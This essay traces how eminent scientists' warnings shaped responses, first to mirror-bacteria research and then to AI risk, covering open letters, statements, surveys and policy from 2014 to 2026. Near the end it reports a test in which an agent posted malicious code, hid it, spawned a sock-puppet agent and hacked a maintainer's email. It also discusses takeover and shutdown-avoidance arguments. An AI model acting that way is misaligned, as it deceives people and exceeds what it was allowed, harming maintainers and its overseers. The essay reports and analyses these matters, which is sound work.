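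These endorsements are less independent than their number suggests. Eleven of the 38 signatories advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit financed by Coefficient Giving and others. The fund requested the National Academies' workshop and provides staff support for the Carnegie group. Gillum and Daemmrich report in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* that it also helped to pay for another workshop in Washington. Two of the Carnegie group's four chairs signed the original warning, as did Nicotra. None of this is improper, and the National Academies gave sceptics a platform. But the German committee's review is stronger confirmation than another statement from people who already agreed.

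### Is it possible, and would it be so dangerous?

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Adamala and colleagues agree that nobody could make one now. Scientists cannot yet make mirror versions of all the necessary parts, and no one has assembled even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. The usual estimate is that making a mirror organism will take 10 to 30 years. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) suggest in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that investing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that time.

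Scientists disagree about whether how far off mirror life is gives a reason to delay restrictions. Zhu thinks it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research. In *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala told Scientific American that the remaining steps do not depend on breakthroughs that may never come. If she is right, an early ban would be easier to agree on because hardly anyone would have to stop their work.

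Critics of the biological argument point to glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces. Glycans exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even on germs, and the immune system can recognise both, so it might notice a mirror bacterium. Mirror bacteria could also starve, since many nutrients are chiral. The signatories reply that nutrients with no handedness are common enough in many places, including inside living hosts. At the National Academies' workshop, speakers questioned whether mirror organisms would survive in nature, and one noted that biologists' data come from species that survived, not the many that failed. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a wide range of opinion and no consensus.

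Researchers could safely settle part of this dispute by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which doesn't require making anything that reproduces. Fady's centre has drawn up a list of such experiments. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but Ireland describes the evidence on immune evasion as less certain. Researchers would have to make a whole mirror bacterium to test how it would fare in the wild.

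Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts the danger at "about position 382" on a list of threats to humanity. Someone could share that view and still oppose building the organism, because the benefits look so small. Mirror bacteria might serve as factories for mirror-image drugs, but chemists can already make such molecules in other ways. Giving up mirror bacteria is worthwhile whenever

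P(disaster if someone builds them) > benefit given up / loss in a disaster

Suppose mirror bacteria would be worth $10 billion more than the alternatives, and a disaster would kill 100 million people, with each life valued at $1 million. The loss would be $100 trillion, so a ban would make sense if the chance of disaster were above one in 10,000. Ellington's objection would defeat this case for a ban only if it lowered the estimated probability below that level.

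The signatories also considered and rejected lowering the probability by weakening the bacteria, as biologists did with E. coli in the 1970s. A mirror strain that needed an artificial nutrient would be less likely to survive an accidental escape, but someone could later remove the safeguard far more easily than they could create the strain. The signatories doubted that mirror antibiotics or mirror phages could stop an outbreak, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

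### The argument over ribosomes

The hardest dispute is about the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins, and Zhu argues that it might produce useful medicines more efficiently than ordinary chemistry. Adamala would stop research short of building one, because she thinks it would then be fairly straightforward to make a mirror organism. Zhu sees a large gap between a mirror ribosome and a mirror organism.

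Both have relevant interests. Zhu's laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, so restrictions could affect his work more than that of most of the 38. He also knows from experience how difficult the work is. Adamala's willingness to give up her own project counts in her favour, though it does not show that she has put the line in the right place. Ellington thinks mirror life is a minor danger, so it is significant that he told the National Academies' workshop a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Fady would accept mirror ribosomes in cell-free manufacturing if nobody ever put them into a living or synthetic cell, but that condition would be difficult to enforce.

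The case for a ban is weaker for mirror ribosomes than for mirror bacteria. A mirror ribosome may have greater medical value, and it cannot cause a pandemic by itself. Banning it would prevent a disaster only if someone would otherwise have gone on to build a mirror bacterium.

### Why agreement came so quickly

Few biologists now defend making mirror bacteria, and the main reason seems to be that they lose so little by giving them up. Nobody had built one, no government had a stockpile to protect, and no important industry depended on them. Companies interested in mirror-image drugs could continue their work because the signatories had exempted mirror molecules. The ribosome dispute supports this explanation. The same eminent people and the same technical report have not produced agreement there, where a ban could hinder scientists' current work.

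Publishing the technical case with the appeal also helped. Sagan had publicised nuclear winter weeks before his paper came out, but in 2024 immunologists and ecologists could check the relevant chapters on the day the story broke, and the German committee had a definite technical case to review.

The contribution of the famous names is harder to judge. The Purdue chemists had raised the same danger in the same journal 32 years earlier, and funders still paid for mirror-cell research. But the chemists' letter was brief, and Relman says the danger still seemed almost purely theoretical well into the 2000s. The 38 had better evidence as well as better-known names, so comparing the two warnings cannot show how much the names mattered. Their standing surely helped them get hearings with governments and the press. It had less to do with ending the research, because Adamala and Glass had changed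 their minds before the warning became public. Relman and a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy persuaded Glass by visiting him and going through the arguments and counterarguments.

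## Hawking, Russell and the first AI letters, 2014 to 2022

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, concluded that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). But in 2014 two institutes were still doing almost all the work on preventing this, and they spent $1.75 million between them, according to an estimate in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*.

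### Three early warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more specific than Turing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in Science, Wiener (1960) reported that machines could learn to beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried that a fast machine might do harm before its operators understood what it was doing. He also warned that it would pursue the goal it was given, even if its owner had meant something else. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible might bankrupt its owner with unsold stock. A machine trained on war games might win on points but sacrifice "national survival".

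I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wanted this to happen, and Gizmodo points out that his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. People who quote him often leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

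All three men were eminent, but no research programme followed. Their standing was not enough by itself, but they had also not asked for money or an institution, and computers were too primitive for anyone to test the worry.

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its 25 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, chosen partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, though it also favoured research on verifying how complex systems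 would behave. The chairs noted that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

### Hawking's fame and Russell's standing

In May 2014 the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a warning about AI in The Independent. (Wilczek had reassured the public about particle colliders in 1999.) Their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, used a Hollywood film about AI as its starting point. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They also argued that people would not simply wait if aliens announced that they would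 arrive in a few decades.

The article gave no probability or date, and asked readers only to think about what they could do to improve the odds. It said that little serious research was under way outside four non-profit institutes. According to the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014), Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Tegmark had also co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute.

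Hawking and Russell brought different kinds of authority. Hawking was the most famous living physicist, and the newspaper put his name in the headline. He was well qualified to say what physical law allows, but not how soon engineers might build such a machine or whether they could control it. Few newspaper readers had heard of Russell, but he had co-written the standard AI textbook, so other AI researchers could not easily dismiss him as an outsider.

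The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at much greater length that year in his book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A machine with a slightly wrong goal could therefore cause a disaster without any malice, like Wiener's bottle factory on a much larger scale. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed the media's excitement to both the book and recent comments by Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, so the effect of Hawking's fame on the coverage is hard to isolate. Researchers later tested a video of Hawking in an experiment.

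### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, then run by volunteers, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. A week later it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which more than 11,000 people eventually signed. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) lists coverage by 13 outlets, including the BBC.

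This time, AI insiders headed the list of signatories. In the version of the letter reprinted in AAAI's magazine, the first names were Russell and the society's president, Tom Dietterich. Soon after them came the founders of the AI company DeepMind, along with Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Hawking was 46th. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the 25 members of the 2009 panel, and at least eight of them, including both chairs, were among the letter's early signatories.

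The letter won such wide agreement partly because its recommendations were modest. It called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and never mentioned extinction or superintelligence, so even someone who thought the long-term danger negligible could sign it. Suppose a given researcher would sign with probability 90% if the risk were serious and 60% if it were not. A reader who initially saw a 5% chance that the risk was serious should then raise that estimate to only about 7% on seeing the signature. The signatories were also asking for more research in their own field, so they gave up very little by signing, whereas the biologists in 1974 had called for a halt to their own experiments.

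### Musk's money

On 15 January Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute quoted him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and wrote that this widespread agreement had moved him to give.

The letter and the Puerto Rico conference, which Musk attended, probably persuaded him that there were capable people to fund and gave him a respectable reason to announce the funding. The letter probably did not convince him that AI was dangerous, since he had compared AI research to "summoning the demon" the previous October. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also described him as one of its advisers (CSER, 2015).

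Nearly 300 teams applied, and in mid-2015 the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million. A research centre under Bostrom was to receive $1.5 million. The other grants averaged about $150,000 and would last up to three years. One team would study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others would work on making AI explain its decisions, on human control of weapons, and on the economic effects of AI. Russell, Dietterich and several other signatories won grants.

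Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later helped to start the campaign against mirror life, added $1.186 million to the programme because there were more good proposals than it could fund. The foundation called the programme the first to explicitly seek to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, but thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. Deep learning was under-represented, perhaps because the small budgets had led some strong applicants to withdraw. That now looks like a significant gap, because deep learning produced the systems that later made AI safety urgent.

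### "They are not AI researchers"

Critics quickly pointed out that the most famous people warning about AI had never worked on it. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a blog post, made this complaint about Hawking, Musk and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. It quoted the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought the popular dystopia confused intelligence with autonomy, since a machine could be intelligent without acting on its own. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) mocked the three men as "A.I. Avengers" and consulted LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of the start-up Vicarious, who were much less worried. Hawking, like Sagan before him, had made the subject famous but also easier for opponents to attack.

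The complaint was fair in Hawking's case, but Russell was as well qualified as anyone. Etzioni and all four researchers whom Popular Science consulted were early signatories of the letter. The critics were therefore wrong to suggest that AI researchers saw nothing worth studying, but the organisers could not cite their signatures as evidence that these researchers believed a catastrophe was approaching.

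Another reply was that building today's systems does not make someone good at forecasting those of 2050. Nobody had a track record of forecasting superintelligence, and AI researchers had an interest in avoiding talk of danger, much as Smalley had with nanotechnology. AI researchers as a group were also less dismissive than the press suggested. The World Economic Forum article described a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines to match people in most professions this century, though they found the date very hard to predict.

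Etzioni's distinction is still valid, but it is no longer very reassuring. Companies now deliberately build AI agents that carry out long tasks without supervision, because customers want them. Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have also become prominent in warning about AI, so nobody can now say that the alarm comes only from outside the field.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, gave the best-known reason not to worry. In February 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, he told Splinter in an interview (*The case against killer robots*) that he saw no "realistic path" from his and his colleagues' work to such a danger. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he told a conference a year later that "worrying about killer robots today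 is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars".

Ng also argued that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash job losses, and that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote a reply to the Mars comparison: nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are spending heavily on making AI more capable. A better comparison, according to the reply, would be a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that safety research may take a long time. If dangerous machines were 40 years away and learning to control them took 30, the work would have to begin within ten years, even if the danger still seemed remote.

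Ng's argument about jobs was the weakest of his three, because the 2015 grants paid for research on both problems. His point about sentience also failed, since neither Wiener's bottle factory nor Bostrom's machine needs to be conscious to cause harm.

Ng's view of the timing is now out of date. The deep learning he and his colleagues were working on led to systems that converse, write software and act on their own. Progress was faster than even researchers who took the long-term risk seriously had expected. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, one of the chairs of the 2009 panel, listed common sense as an important unknown. His example was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam". Computers could not then reliably tell whether "it" meant the ball or the table, but modern language models do so easily. This fast progress shows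 that it was not too early to study the catastrophe, though it does not prove that the catastrophe will happen.

### From principles to papers

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles. Several thousand AI researchers signed them, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). The 23 principles went further than the letter by including existential risk and a call for developers to cooperate so that none of them cut corners on safety. But no outsider could hold signatories to the principles, and the leading companies have since raced one another to build more capable systems.

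A technical paper of 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave researchers more to do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning philosophers' concerns into a research agenda. It set out five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- stopping a system from gaming its reward
- supervising work that people cannot check in full
- letting a system explore without doing damage
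- keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions

The paper's lead author, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy assess the 2015 grant applications. Two of his co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter as graduate students and won grants. Haas recommends looking for this kind of evidence, though all three might well have written the paper anyway.

Spending on AI safety roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and reached perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had safety programmes. AI Impacts attributes most of the growth in 2015 to one of the two original institutes and to the first industry researchers. Musk's gift paid out $2 million a year, so it can explain less than half of the increase between 2014 and 2016. Open Philanthropy soon became a larger funder. It gave $5.5 million towards a new centre under Russell at Berkeley, according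 to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell's standing in the field mattered in a way that Hawking's fame could not, because Russell could supervise students and run a laboratory.

Progress in AI probably did more than any endorsement to change researchers' minds. Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later many of his colleagues felt differently, mainly, he thought, because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Deep learning would have drawn attention to AI's dangers without Hawking, though perhaps a few years later. The organisers and donors turned that attention into jobs and grants, and the signatures of people in the field made it easier for young academics to apply for them.

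The field of AI safety grew but stayed small. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research since 2015. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still called AI safety a "nascent research community" despite endorsements by Russell and Bostrom, and noted that the community had no independent conference.

Researchers also moved away from the early theoretical questions. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations, the abstract theory of how ideal agents reason and choose, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60% over the same period, as companies released chatbots that researchers could test. The early advocates had helped establish the field, but the technology largely determined what researchers studied.

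### Little change in policy

Governments grew more interested in AI during these years, but mostly in its economic and ethical effects. *Activism by the AI Community* counts more than 30 national and international AI strategies to which researchers had contributed. In October 2016 the Obama administration concluded in a report on AI that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. Juric and colleagues found a severe lack of research into concrete policies, so an official who wanted to act would have had few proposals to choose from.

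Some of the letter's signatories did not want officials to focus on catastrophe. Ryan Calo, a law professor and early signatory, wrote an essay on AI policy that rejected claims of a coming apocalypse. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society quotes him as finding nothing to suggest that AI could model even "the intelligence of a lower mammal in full". The broad AI law that the European Commission proposed in 2021 regulated particular uses, such as hiring and policing, and had no special rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

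By the end of 2022, no major government required AI developers to assess catastrophic risks before releasing a model. The 2014 article and the 2015 letter had called for more research, not regulation, so the lack of such a requirement is not good evidence that governments had ignored eminent scientists.

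## Hinton, Bengio and AI extinction risk since 2023

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays and working computer code. Within seven months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning that AI might cause human extinction. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT. All three had signed the mild open letter of 2015, but LeCun dismissed the new warnings.

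### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described the companies as locked in an "out-of-control race". Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed, and the letter had more than 50,000 signatures within two months. The companies did not pause, and Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in March 2023.

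Some people signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with much of it, though newspaper readers would naturally have taken each signature as support for a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. One signatory had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but he expected the famous names to give the letter public impact.

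The signatories had different reasons for signing. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies a way to justify being cautious. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, since "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". James Koppel, who did fear extinction, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build such systems. More of them stressed nearer-term dangers, such as convincing misinformation, better phishing emails, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), criticized the engineering, saying that civil engineers with a new way to build a bridge don't just build one and let the public try it.

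All of them thought AI was moving too fast, and none wanted to leave it entirely to the free market. The letter is therefore decent evidence that many experts wanted slower, more regulated development, but poor evidence of how many expected a catastrophe. Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, so the proportions are rough.

### Two changes of mind

Hinton did not sign the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google, his employer, until he had left. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he told Google of his decision to leave in March, and the New York Times published his reasons on 1 May. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

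According to MIT Sloan, Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but two things changed his mind. First, GPT-4 had perhaps a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it held far more knowledge than any one person, so its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Second, copies of a model can be trained on different material and immediately share what they learn, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

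Bengio had what TIME calls a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and spent the winter and much of the spring coming to terms with it. Matuschak's notes, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, record him saying in April 2023 that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. That August, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore how people might misuse his research, and that he had also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

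These reversals carry more weight than Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning because Hinton and Bengio understood the technology and each was admitting that his life's work might do great harm. They gave up little materially, since Hinton was 75 and Bengio kept his university post. Their judgments were also not fully independent, because they had worked in the same small circle for decades and were reacting to the same products. Their expertise in how neural networks learn helps them judge how capable machines may become, but it helps much less in judging whether a capable machine would try to take control, or whether anyone could stop it.

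Hinton's resignation quickly got him a hearing. He told the Guardian that Senator Bernie Sanders, Musk and the White House had all contacted him within a week of the news (The Decoder, 2023).

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. The chief executives of three frontier AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had not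 signed.

Some of the less prominent signatories are more informative. Eric Horvitz, who signed as Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had chaired the 2009 panel that reported "overall skepticism" about losing control of AI. Barto also signed, as did Alan Robock, the climate scientist who had helped revive research on nuclear winter.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Researchers who worry in private may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of signatories shows them that respected colleagues agree. The list may also encourage others to profess a worry because scientists they admire do, as Kuran and Sunstein would predict.

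Unlike the pause letter, the statement explicitly mentioned extinction, so a sceptic could not easily sign it for other reasons. But it did not give a probability, date or remedy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it sincerely, since a 1% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The statement also required nothing of the companies. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei went on training larger models after signing it, whereas the biologists of 1974 had named particular experiments and stopped doing them.

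### Britain's response

Rishi Sunak's government had started work on AI before the statement came out. At the end of March it proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, and in April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The statement therefore cannot have put extinction on Sunak's agenda, but the pause letter and Hinton's resignation were already public and may have helped to do so.

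Sunak responded to the statement at once. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he shared the statement online and told broadcasters he wanted people "to be reassured". Eight days after the statement's release, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

The statement and the summit are linked mostly by timing. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, pointed to the technology when he explained the decision to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment, and nobody could predict what they would be able to do.

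The statement is more closely linked to the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted it in full before announcing the institute on 26 October. He said leaders had a responsibility to act because many of the companies building the technology were themselves worried, an appeal to the companies' warnings more than to the professors'. He also told people not to lose sleep over the danger, acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, and said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". A speech is weak evidence of motive, but the statement plainly gave him a respectable way to raise a subject that would have sounded eccentric from a prime minister a year earlier.

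The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration mentioned problems of control but not extinction. Nine companies also made a voluntary agreement with a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, to work together on testing the companies' next models before release.

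Bengio's role is the best-documented link. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, inspired by the reports of the United Nations climate panel. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), and Clifford called persuading him an achievement. The first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, appeared in January 2025, and the UK Government said in a press release that he would stay on as chair for the rest of the year. His scientific standing would have qualified him even if he had never warned about AI. But the appointment gave a leading endorser a continuing place in international policy, which is how Haas thinks expert networks remain influential after press coverage fades.

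### The White House and the state laws

President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and also addressed bias, fraud and job losses. The White House had contacted Hinton in May, and Bengio and Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee in July. The scientists had access to the government, but that doesn't prove they changed the order. Officials had also been negotiating with AI companies since the spring, and Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries.

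California is a better test, because the scientists backed a specific bill. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over disasters with mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Hinton, Bengio and Russell urged lawmakers to pass it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images helped start the deep learning boom.

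The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, he feared it would burden California's AI companies and objected that it ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. A politician could find eminent scientists on either side, as with Franck and Oppenheimer in 1945.

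Newsom then asked Li and other experts for advice, and their report recommended transparency. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Hinton and Bengio supported, is similar but requires reporting within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

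The scientists were no less famous when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 than when he vetoed SB 1047, but the second bill placed a lighter burden on AI companies. It mainly requires disclosure, and much of this resembles what the leading companies had already promised to do. The campaign for SB 1047 probably still helped SB 53 by making it look moderate and leaving Newsom with a problem he had promised to address.

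### More prestige and less influence

Nine days after the veto, Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He shared it with the physicist John Hopfield, and Hassabis shared the chemistry prize the next day. Hinton used the attention to repeat his warning, including in his speech at the Nobel banquet.

Meanwhile, governments were losing interest. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next month's summit, in Paris, was called the "AI Action Summit", dropping "safety" from the name. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final declaration, although Bengio's report had come out less than two weeks before. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed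 its equivalent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Hinton and Bengio warned about AI extinction risk in both 2023 and 2025, and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in between. If prestige had been driving policy, he should have had more influence in 2025 than in 2023, but the 2024 US election and the AI race with China outweighed it.

The scientists responded by asking for more. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. A month later Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Unlike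 the extinction statement, this one would have stopped the companies' main project, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign it. (A bill to ban superintelligence followed in 2026.)

### The Hinton Lectures

In November 2026 Hinton hosted the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety held on three consecutive nights in a Toronto theatre. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists the insurer Manulife as presenting partner, a sign of how respectable the subject had become. The speaker was Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student. He later helped develop the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

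Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano also wanted AI companies to stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". That demand makes his warning more credible because he sits on an OpenAI board.

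A number is more useful than the 2023 statement's silence, but a quiet year would barely test it. Suppose a reader is evenly torn between Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1%. If no takeover happens in the next year, the probability that Christiano's figure was the right one falls only from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

Christiano did have evidence of a kind that nobody had in 2023. In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) relays his account of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a task, but the project's human maintainer was an obstacle. The agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and hacked the maintainer's email. It used deception in pursuit of a goal, as theorists had predicted, though this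 was far from a takeover. The institute itself exists partly because of the warnings of 2023.

### Do the signatories speak for their field?

Critics object that a list of volunteers does not show what the scientists who did not sign think. Surveys are a better guide, and in the largest, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 10% or more. In the 2023 round, the median estimate for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%.

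Severin Field also ran a smaller survey, in which 111 people with training or experience in AI rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
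| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The first two percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that the risk deserves researchers' attention and that people exaggerate it. This view may be quite common, but people cannot express it by signing or not signing a statement.

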